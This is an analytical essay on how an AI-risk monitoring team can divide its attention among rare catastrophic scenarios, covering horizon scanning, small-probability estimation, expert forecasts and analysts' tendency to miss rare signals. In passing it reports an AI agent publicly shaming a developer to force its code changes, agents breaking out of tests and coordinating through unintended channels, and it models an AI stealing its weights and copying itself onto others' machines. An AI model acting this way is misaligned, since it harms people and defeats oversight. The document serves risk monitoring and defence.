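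Governments have had trouble using the results of their horizon scans. Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence*, summarise reviews of scanning in UK government agencies and in a network of Australian and New Zealand agencies. The reviews found that the results fitted poorly with officials' decisions and priorities. Officials also lacked the capacity to deal with uncertainty and keep an open mind about unlikely futures. The agencies rarely evaluated their scans properly or showed how the information could help with a decision.

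Adding sources and experts doesn't solve these problems. Garnett and colleagues worked on a three-year scan for the UK's environment department and its partners that searched over 600 online sources and involved more than 250 people. It rated issues ranging from ash dieback, a tree disease, to a smart surfboard. They report that using more experts to check findings had not made the findings more certain, and that complaints about the choice of experts had sometimes discredited the results.

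A scan can lead to action when it serves someone with a decision to make, as the Australian disease-detection system did. According to Wintle and colleagues, the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government then began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. It already controlled its borders, so it could act on a single report without waiting for scientists to agree on how large the danger was.

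Tse's account includes one AI signal close to the incidents of 2026. An AI agent had published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to an open-source project. A team that noticed this could have asked what else an agent might do to people who stood in its way. But Tse's post appeared in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and doesn't say when staff discussed the story, so it can't show that scanning gave early warning. A fair test would check whether a list that a team had dated and closed before July included agents breaking out of a test or coordinating through a channel nobody had meant them to use. It would also count everything else on the list, because a scan that named 500 dangers would probably have included those two.

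### Stopping a search that has no natural end

A search for unexpected signals has no clear end, unlike a check against a list of indicators. There is always another forum to read, and finding nothing so far may only mean that the analyst hasn't looked hard enough. In principle, the analyst should stop when another hour of scanning would prevent less harm than an hour of routine work, but nobody can make that comparison for a danger they haven't thought of yet.

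A statistical rule developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing can help analysts decide when to stop searching a set of sources. Suppose they have sorted 200 signals into kinds, and 30 are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next signal from the same sources will be of a new kind is then about 30 in 200, or 15 per cent. If this falls to 2 per cent, the analysts should stop or try other sources. But the rule measures only novelty, and most new kinds of signal are harmless. Analysts can also keep the figure high by defining the kinds narrowly.

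The team therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on what the scan finds. Singapore's weekly hour is one example. Four analysts could meet for an hour every Monday, one could spend another hour on discarded items, and the team could spend three hours following up the most promising issues. That is eight hours a week, or 2 per cent of capacity. Adding those hours to the existing reserve of 40 would raise average turnaround for routine work from 1 day to 1.25 days in the earlier queue model. Taking them from first checks instead would cut the number of signals checked each week from 50 to 30.

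The team also needs to limit how many issues it carries forward and how long it keeps each one. If three issues are open at a time, each gets an hour a week. If each stays open for 12 weeks, the team can take on a new one every four weeks. If it kept adding issues at that rate without closing any, it would have 13 open after a year, and each would get about 14 minutes a week.

Scanning processes can easily omit deadlines for decisions. In the process Garnett and colleagues describe, issues the experts can't agree on go back into the database, where later scans can consider them alongside new evidence. This preserves earlier work, but the description includes no deadline, so an issue could be reconsidered indefinitely without anyone rejecting it or taking responsibility for it.

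On the closing date, the team should either drop the issue or promote it, by adding it to the list of scenarios with its own indicators or by proposing it for active analysis. If 12 hours of work haven't moved the issue up one of Ansoff's levels, from a vague sense of threat to a known source or from a known source to a definite harm, more hours of the same kind probably won't help. The team should decide sooner if the evidence suddenly becomes much stronger. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) compares periodic planning with a system that responds to signals in "real time", and a team can use both.

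A fixed trial also makes it easier to decide whether to wait on a tail scenario or investigate it. Bengston describes a business model in which an organisation may wait and watch if stakes are low or uncertainty is high, and should investigate if inaction could be costly. A possible catastrophe is very uncertain but could do great damage, so the model supports both waiting and investigating. A twelve-hour trial is long enough to learn something about the issue, and wastes little time if the issue comes to nothing.

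However, some changes take much longer than 12 weeks. Garnett and colleagues cite an estimate that a weak signal may take five to ten years to become a trend, though disruptive technologies can move faster. A team with a 12-week limit might have dropped synthetic meat several times before it became important. A longer limit would help with slow issues, but fewer new ones would get attention. With three places open and a year for each issue, the team could examine only three issues a year instead of 13.

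The team should therefore keep a record of each issue it drops. The analyst can note in a few lines why the team dropped it and what observation would reopen it, and the team can reread these notes once a year. If someone who didn't know about the earlier report raises the issue again, it should get another 12 weeks, because two independent reports are better evidence than one.

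## Whether small probabilities can be estimated, and the case for preparing to respond instead

A team that ranks its work by expected loss needs a probability for every scenario. A team that reserves some attention for unlikely scenarios can use rougher estimates, but it still has to choose five out of hundreds of possible scenarios. Neither team can choose well if nobody can tell a one-in-a-hundred danger from a one-in-a-million one.

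### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that an AI system copies itself onto strangers' computers this year and stays there. The team's indicator list is based on five steps, from obtaining the weights to replacing deleted copies. The analyst gives each step a one-in-16 chance, multiplies the five chances, and reports a probability of about one in a million.

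Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The probability the team needs also covers the case in which it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, the first term is 0.99 in a million and the second is 10 in a million. The overall estimate is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analyst made a mistake. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at 1 per cent and varies the other guess, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

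| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance, per million | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 | 99.9% |

A 1 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed hardly affects a larger estimate. If the analyst had reported 10 per cent, the overall probability would lie between 9.9 and 10.9 per cent, however likely the event is if the analysis is flawed. The problem therefore arises only with very small probabilities, which teams use to justify ignoring something. In the attention formula, an elevenfold rise in probability can add 1.7 bits of attention, more than half the capacity in the worked example.

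The analyst's argument is flawed because multiplying the five chances assumes that the steps are independent, and a system that can steal its own weights is probably good at breaking into other computers too. If the first step has a one-in-16 chance and each later step succeeds half the time once the previous one has, the chance of all five succeeding is one in 256.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The independence assumption is a modelling error. Another occurred in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers were expert physicists who knew how much depended on the answer. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.

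It is hard to say how often arguments like this are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in the leading journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, though mostly in rounding and copying. When an analyst multiplies five guesses to estimate a probability, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument seems likely to be above 1 per cent.

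Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven, a safety analysis put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. They corrected the argument and got a figure below one in a trillion. The "chance if flawed" can therefore be tiny, and Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

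A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, both will be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the overall estimate in our example falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. But if two analysts take the same assumption from the same paper, their arguments are not independent. This will be common in AI monitoring, where most assumptions come from a few papers and test results.

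A team with only one argument that a scenario is unlikely can set a minimum for its probability estimate, about one in 100,000 under the guesses above. This minimum should apply only to scenarios with a plausible route to the harm, because otherwise anyone could take up analysts' time by inventing a disaster. Ord and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out.

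### How far estimates of AI risk differ

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are based on people's judgement rather than calculation, and those people disagree widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups differed most over AI. The median AI expert gave the 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI used earlier, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimate of 2.4 million expected deaths a year to about 300,000.

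The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In a smaller exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately chose 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical group, a ratio of about 170 to one.

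Some of the spread may reflect who took part. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a leading concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate for the risk of extinction from AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before asking them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities, so their answers would probably have changed less, but the institute hadn't tested them this way.

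Checking who forecasts better might help settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Across four such results, superforecasters' average estimate was 9.7 per cent and experts' was 24.6 per cent.

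This is weak evidence for the experts' higher estimates of risk, because both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology and were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the trend. Most importantly for a monitoring team, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the team can't decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe by checking who was right about a mathematics contest. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

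### What each survey counts as a catastrophe

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about two kinds of AI harm. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the lesser harm as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the greater as a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Forecasters estimated the probability of the greater harm under two scenarios, slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

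The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were asked about something between the two.

| What counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | To 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to rights or democracy | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk; highest 21.5% |
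| More than a tenth of people die within five years because of AI | To 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| The same | To 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Human extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

The third and fourth rows give the median expert's view. Answers from the same panel in the same month could therefore lead to one headline that AI catastrophe is "likely" and another that it is "very unlikely". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* uses another threshold, at least 10 million deaths, and 40 per cent of its respondents gave such a catastrophe at least a 5 per cent chance.

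Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. The institute's panel estimated that if the lesser event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the experts' 62 per cent chance of the event by 2050 gives about 16 per cent by 2031. Saeri's experts put the chance of catastrophe from a single category, dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, over a slightly shorter period and with a much higher threshold for deaths. They seem to have been more pessimistic, even allowing for the gradual and intangible harms that their definition includes.

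Saeri and colleagues discuss why. They chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the specialists rated only the risks they worked on, which might especially worry them. Some had nominated themselves. But the experts were not simply assuming that nobody would act. When asked to suppose that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still gave all 24 at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10 per cent.

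### When a tail scenario turns out to be likely

A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year, twice what the ten-analyst team assumed for each of its five scenarios. If all five were this likely, the team would see one about every ten years instead of every twenty.

Such a scenario should move into routine monitoring. Ranking by expected loss would probably give it hours without special protection, and a named analyst and a regular report would give it the deadlines that protect other routine work. If the team moved a scenario along with its four weekly hours and kept the reserve at 40 hours, average turnaround in the earlier queue model would rise from 1 day to 1.1 days. That small delay is worth accepting if the experts are right, and the team can reverse the decision if they turn out to be too pessimistic.

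Before moving a scenario, the team should check which version of it is likely. The expert survey's category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from malware to biological weapons. A $100 billion loss and a pandemic that kills 100 million people would both count as catastrophic, but they have very different probabilities. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If AI caused much of this loss and several years were counted together, fraud alone could reach $100 billion without any single large event. Fraud on that scale belongs in routine work, while the pandemic remains a tail scenario and stays in the reserve.

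### The case for spending the hours on response

If estimates are this poor, a team might do better to prepare to respond to disasters than to try to foresee them. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence and strategy, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that warning failures recur because the evidence before a surprise is ambiguous and people interpret it to fit what they already expect. The usual remedies have drawbacks. An agency that warns more readily raises more false alarms, and people stop believing it. Reforms introduced after a disaster remain on paper but lose their substance in the quiet years that follow. Betts thought better procedures would help only modestly, so planners should also prepare to survive a failure of warning.

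The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky generalised the point in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. Anticipation works when people know what is coming and what to do about it. Otherwise they spend heavily on defences against dangers that never arrive and have less left for those that do. General resources such as money, skills and communications help even against dangers nobody predicted.

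Preparing to respond can help when probabilities are uncertain. Suppose each of ten scenarios has a 1 per cent chance of happening per year and would do £1 billion of harm, and a team can spend 100 hours on one of two tasks. Watching for one scenario would raise the chance of an early warning by 40 percentage points, and a warning would halve the harm, so this would prevent an expected £2 million of harm a year. Agreeing with cloud companies on who may shut down machines at night would reduce the harm in all ten scenarios by 5 per cent, preventing an expected £5 million a year.

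If every scenario is ten times less likely than assumed, both figures fall by a factor of ten and the agreement is still the better choice. If the team is wrong about which scenario is likeliest, its 100 hours of watching may be wasted, but the agreement still covers the one that happens. Preparing to respond therefore requires less knowledge of probabilities than watching does. But it requires measures that work across many scenarios, and the example assumes that one exists.

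Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this reasoning to AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no comparable past events to count, no accepted theory to deduce an answer from, and no tested record on such questions. The tournament's results support the last point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They recommend resilience as the main policy against catastrophic risks. If they are right about the pace, societies will have time to learn from smaller accidents. Some members of the institute's panel likewise expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

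The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues gives planners similar advice without abandoning forecasts. Military planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how probable it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and lack adequate preparation. According to the report, plans for the harder cases often provide tools that work in easier ones.

### Late recognition and permanent harm

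A response plan does nothing until somebody realises it is needed. In the calculation above, suppose that the agreement with cloud companies helps only if the team calls them within a day of the event's start, and that without monitoring the team would learn of the event that soon in only half of cases. The agreement is then worth £2.5 million a year, hardly more than the monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the need for detection, since their list of resilience measures includes early warning systems and incident reporting.

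A team that prepares to respond still has to monitor, but recognising an event that has begun is easier than predicting one because the evidence is stronger. A duty phone that cloud companies know to call, or an automatic alert when the same unknown model appears on unconnected machines, may be enough. The case for response therefore supports moving staff hours from prediction to fast recognition, but not ending monitoring.

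Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort scenarios in which people lose control of AI by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to interrupt once it starts. The mildest cases, called deviation, cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. In bounded loss of control, the damage is great and containment is difficult, perhaps very costly, but possible. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction.

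Resilience is a good strategy for deviation and often for bounded loss of control, but after extinction nobody would be left to recover or learn. A policy of learning from accidents also assumes that smaller accidents will come first, which nothing guarantees. Preparing to respond therefore fails in some of the scenarios that the reserve of attention was meant to cover.

Watching may also fail where response fails, because Betts's reasons for expecting warnings to fail apply just as much when the harm is permanent, and a warning can arrive too late for anyone to act on. Stix and colleagues devote much of their work to a third kind of measure, restricting where people deploy AI systems, what those systems can reach and what they have permission to do. A system without access to the internet or to its own weights is less able to copy itself, whether the estimated probability of its doing so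 was one in 100 or one in a million. A monitoring team usually can't impose such limits, but it can identify the systems that lack them and tell whoever can add them. For irreversible scenarios, a few hours spent finding and reporting such systems may do more good than the same hours spent refining a probability estimate.

### Allocation with rough probabilities

A team can divide its time without precise probabilities by sorting scenarios into a few wide bands, such as those below. The hours shown come from the 20 a week that the team reserved for standing looks, on the assumption that one of its five scenarios is in the top band, two are in the second and two are in the third.

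| Chance in the next five years | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Over 10% | Routine monitoring, with a named analyst and a response plan |
| 1% to 10% | Two four-hour looks a week each, and a response plan |
| Under 1%, with a plausible route to the harm | One four-hour look a fortnight each |
| No plausible route | A line in the record, reread once a year |

The third band covers everything from just under one in 100 to one in a billion. Model error makes estimates too imprecise to split it further. If an estimate of one in a million rests on a single argument, the true probability could easily be one in 100,000. The fortnightly look is a guaranteed minimum, however a scenario is ranked. Putting a scenario one band too low is a real mistake, but the team would still spend two hours a week on it, rather than eight.

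Bands won't help if respected estimates fall on both sides of a boundary, as the 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent did. A workable rule is to take the median of several independent estimates and, if it falls close to a boundary and the harm would be permanent, choose the higher band. There is some evidence for using the median, which in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Analysts should write down their estimates before seeing anyone else's, and all use the same format, because the "1 in X" format changed the public's answers so much.

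The team also needs to know when a band has gone out of date. To check, it can make short-run forecasts about events that the scenario depends on, rather than wait for the catastrophe. For self-copying, one question might be whether any test published by the end of March will show a model completing all five steps without help. In work on AI risk from 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried "conditional trees", a method for generating such questions by looking for nearer events whose outcomes would most change people's view of the distant one.

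Each quarter, the team can compare its resolved forecasts with what happened and with what a simple extension of the trend would have predicted. Suppose it gave a 10 per cent chance to each of 20 developments and five of them occurred. If the forecasts were correct and the developments independent, five or more would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the team has probably underestimated the pace of change. It should then reconsider the band of every scenario that relies on the same assumption. Developments in AI tend to come together, though, and five surprises with one cause are weaker evidence than five independent ones. The team shouldn't use the scores to decide whose view of extinction counts for more, because the tournament found no link between forecasting accuracy and views on extinction.

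Quarterly reviews take time, but a year between reviews is too long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that some events should prompt an immediate reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

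The wording of a forecast needs as much care as the number. The institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not resolve the question, because the models were already public. A team using the question to track whether governments were starting to intervene would have recorded no intervention, although one had occurred.

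## Whether people and software notice rare signals

An hour reserved for the self-copying scenario is wasted if the analyst sees the one post that matters but mistakes it for another complaint about spam. Psychologists have studied how well people recognise things they rarely see, mostly using pictures, because airport security officers and radiologists search images for rare things as part of their jobs.

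### Missed targets in cluttered pictures

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects, and varied how many of the pictures contained a tool.

| Pictures with a tool | Pictures per person | Tools missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 7% |
| 10% | 200 | 16% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 30% |

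Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the effect with letters, driving hazards, luggage, mammograms and pictures of skin.

In another run, people searched for several kinds of target that appeared at different rates. They missed 11 per cent of the common kind, 25 per cent of a rarer kind and 52 per cent of the rarest. An analyst who looks for every threat at once is in a similar position, since deepfake fraud turns up daily and a self-copying system may never have turned up. Finding plenty of fraud may do little to keep the analyst alert to self-copying.

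People seem to miss rare items much more often when those items appear less than 1 per cent of the time. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Real AI incidents can be even rarer. Anthropic's three break-ins made up about 0.002 per cent of the test runs it reviewed.

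### Raising the standard of proof

When targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they can still tell a tool from clutter but want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person requires).

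Suppose an analyst scores every item for suspicion. Harmless items score 0 on average and real signals score 2, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who reports everything above 1 misses 16 per cent of real signals and reports 16 per cent of harmless items. Raising the criterion to 1.5 increases misses to 31 per cent and reduces false alarms to 7 per cent, although the analyst is no worse at telling real signals from harmless items.

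Raising the criterion makes sense for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and doesn't care which kind. If one item in 100 is real, that person should report only scores above 3.3, and will miss 90 per cent of the real signals. Raising the criterion becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with tail scenarios.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion for reporting one shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change consistently. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies found the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results were reported with enough data to use. Few of the studies tested target rates below 1 per cent.

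Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, writes that a stricter criterion is an important reason people miss rare targets, but not the only one. People may also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, or press the usual button out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, easily reduced misses by letting people correct their last answer. But haste is only part of the problem, since in other experiments people who had to wait before answering still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare.

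### Experts at work

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 cases, half of them with cancer, to the mammograms that specialists read in a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. They also had specialists read the same cases in a separate session. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent in the separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Other differences between the two settings, such as interruptions in the clinic, may explain part of the gap. Wolfe reports a similar effect among newly trained airport screeners and laboratory staff who read cervical smears.

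Expertise can also narrow what a person notices. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had added a picture of a large black gorilla to five consecutive slices of one scan. Only four radiologists reported it. An analyst who searches a forum for the five steps of self-copying may likewise miss a danger that isn't on any list, so the weekly hour for discarded items shouldn't go to someone who is checking indicators at the same time.

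### Pictures and written reports

There is less evidence about text, which is mostly what monitoring analysts read. In one experiment, people did simulated office work with 300 emails, some of which were cyberattacks. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when they made up 1 per cent of the emails than when they made up 5 or 20 per cent. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a monitoring analyst's work, but the participants were there to do clerical tasks. Someone whose whole job is finding signals might do better.

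Analysts may not always become stricter as clear cases become rarer. When people sort items one at a time and nobody tells them whether they were right, they sometimes begin to count milder cases instead. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people doing the same sorting task became stricter with feedback and more lenient without it. In search tasks, a lack of feedback mostly just weakens the usual tendency to become stricter.

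Analysts soon learn that most of the items they escalated were harmless, but they rarely learn what happened with the items they filed without escalating. The experiments don't show whether this one-sided feedback makes people escalate more or less readily. A team can find out by having its analysts sort the same 50 old items every quarter, mixed with newer ones so that the old ones are harder to remember. If the analysts mark 12 of the 50 for escalation in January and six in October, their threshold for escalating has probably risen. At a minute each, the 50 items take each analyst 50 minutes a quarter.

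### Bursts of practice and a different question

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, including having two people search together and making everyone answer more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It interrupted the long run of mostly empty pictures with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

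Feedback helped in this case, although Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every picture makes the effect worse. The difference probably arises because people learn from feedback how common targets are. During a long run of empty pictures, they learn repeatedly that there was nothing to find, whereas during a burst they learn that there often is, and they carry this expectation into the pictures that follow.

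Incentives also help, but their effect is limited. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. However, when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. Telling analysts that self-copying matters most may therefore not be enough if they never see signs of it.

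Another approach is to ask people which object looks most like a target instead of whether a target is present. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which this change eliminated the effect. An airport couldn't use this method because it would flag an object in every bag, but a monitoring team can because it has already set aside hours for first checks. Each morning, an analyst could choose the three items that most resemble one of the five scenarios, instead of judging whether each item is a real signal. But the effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen object was a target, so the analyst may choose the right item to check and still wrongly dismiss it.

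### Inserted test items

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that sometimes adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag while an officer is inspecting it. If the officer reports the item, the software immediately displays a message that it was a test. Managers track each officer's results, and officers who fall below a set standard in a month must take further training.

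Airports use the system mainly for training and checking performance, but Becker and colleagues studied whether the test items themselves help people find real targets. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. Scattering 50 test displays among 250 ordinary ones helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A single burst of 50 test displays halfway through helped about as much. False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent, but few people mistake an L for a T, so the low rate is weak evidence about ambiguous material.

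In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the test items were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. People examined about as many letters with test items as without them, but with test items they looked first at letters resembling the one that appeared most often in the tests. They never looked at the target in 12.5 per cent of the displays that had one, compared with 17.8 per cent without test items.

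A team that inserts only invented reports of self-copying will therefore probably improve little on its other four scenarios. Test items can't prepare anyone for a scenario nobody has imagined, and they might make such a scenario harder to notice by drawing attention elsewhere. They also may not be the best use of staff, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image.

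Our team of ten could insert three invented signals a week among the 50 real items that reach a first check. At 24 minutes each, they would take a little over an hour of the 20 hours reserved for first checks. The person who writes them shouldn't do first checks, should cover all five scenarios in turn, and should make some signals as dull as real posts. The writer should reveal each test as soon as the analyst records a decision. Otherwise, someone might phone an AI company about an invented incident.

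The analysts would see 39 test items in a quarter. If they recognised 30, their true recognition rate would probably lie between about 60 and 90 per cent, which is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to compare individual analysts. The tests would also make dangerous signals seem more common than they are. The team wants this effect while analysts are reading, but it should keep test items out of the records it uses to estimate probabilities.

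Companies similarly test their staff with fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to steal passwords. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees this way. About 17 per cent reported the message and 7 per cent clicked on it, so at least three quarters did neither. Some may have recognised the email and deleted it, while others may never have opened it. A monitoring team can avoid this ambiguity by requiring analysts to record a decision on every item, including those they drop.

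### Alerts that people learn to dismiss

Readers can also stop examining warnings properly when there are too many. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of studies of such software, reported that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones.

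A doctor is right to override a warning about a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years. A high override rate therefore shows that the software interrupts people too often with warnings they don't act on, but it doesn't show how many dangerous prescriptions are missed. Inserted test items also help here, because the team knows that each one deserved attention. If analysts dismiss 90 per cent of all alerts but only 5 per cent of the test items, they are probably sorting well, but if they dismiss half of the test items too, they have probably stopped reading the alerts.

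Repeated alerts are the easiest to reduce. If 30 websites copy one story about a deceptive AI agent, software should show the analyst one item with a count of 30. The count is useful because a story that spreads from two copies to 30 in a day may deserve another look.

### What language models change

A language model largely removes the limit on reading, because it can read all 2,000 of the team's weekly items in full, at any hour and in many languages. If it reads each item in a fresh session, it has no memory of the thousand harmless ones before it, so it shouldn't grow stricter over the day as a person might.

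It is harder to establish whether the software keeps the right items. Two useful measures are recall, the share of real signals that the software keeps, and precision, the share of kept items that are real signals. Overall accuracy is misleading when signals are rare, because if two of the 2,000 items matter, software that discards everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Even recall can mislead when calculated across all categories. Suppose a test set contains 100 relevant items, of which 95 concern everyday incidents and five concern tail scenarios. Software that keeps 94 of the everyday items and one of the tail items has a recall of 95 per cent, but it has missed four of the five items that the reserve is meant to find. A team should ask for recall by category and the number of examples behind each figure.

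There are seldom enough examples of rare events to test the software well. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy concluded in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (April 2025) that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, partly because such events are too rare to provide much data. Models have improved greatly since then, and forecasting a war is harder than sorting reports about one. But better models don't supply more past cases of AI systems copying themselves, so software meant to notice such cases is still hard to test.

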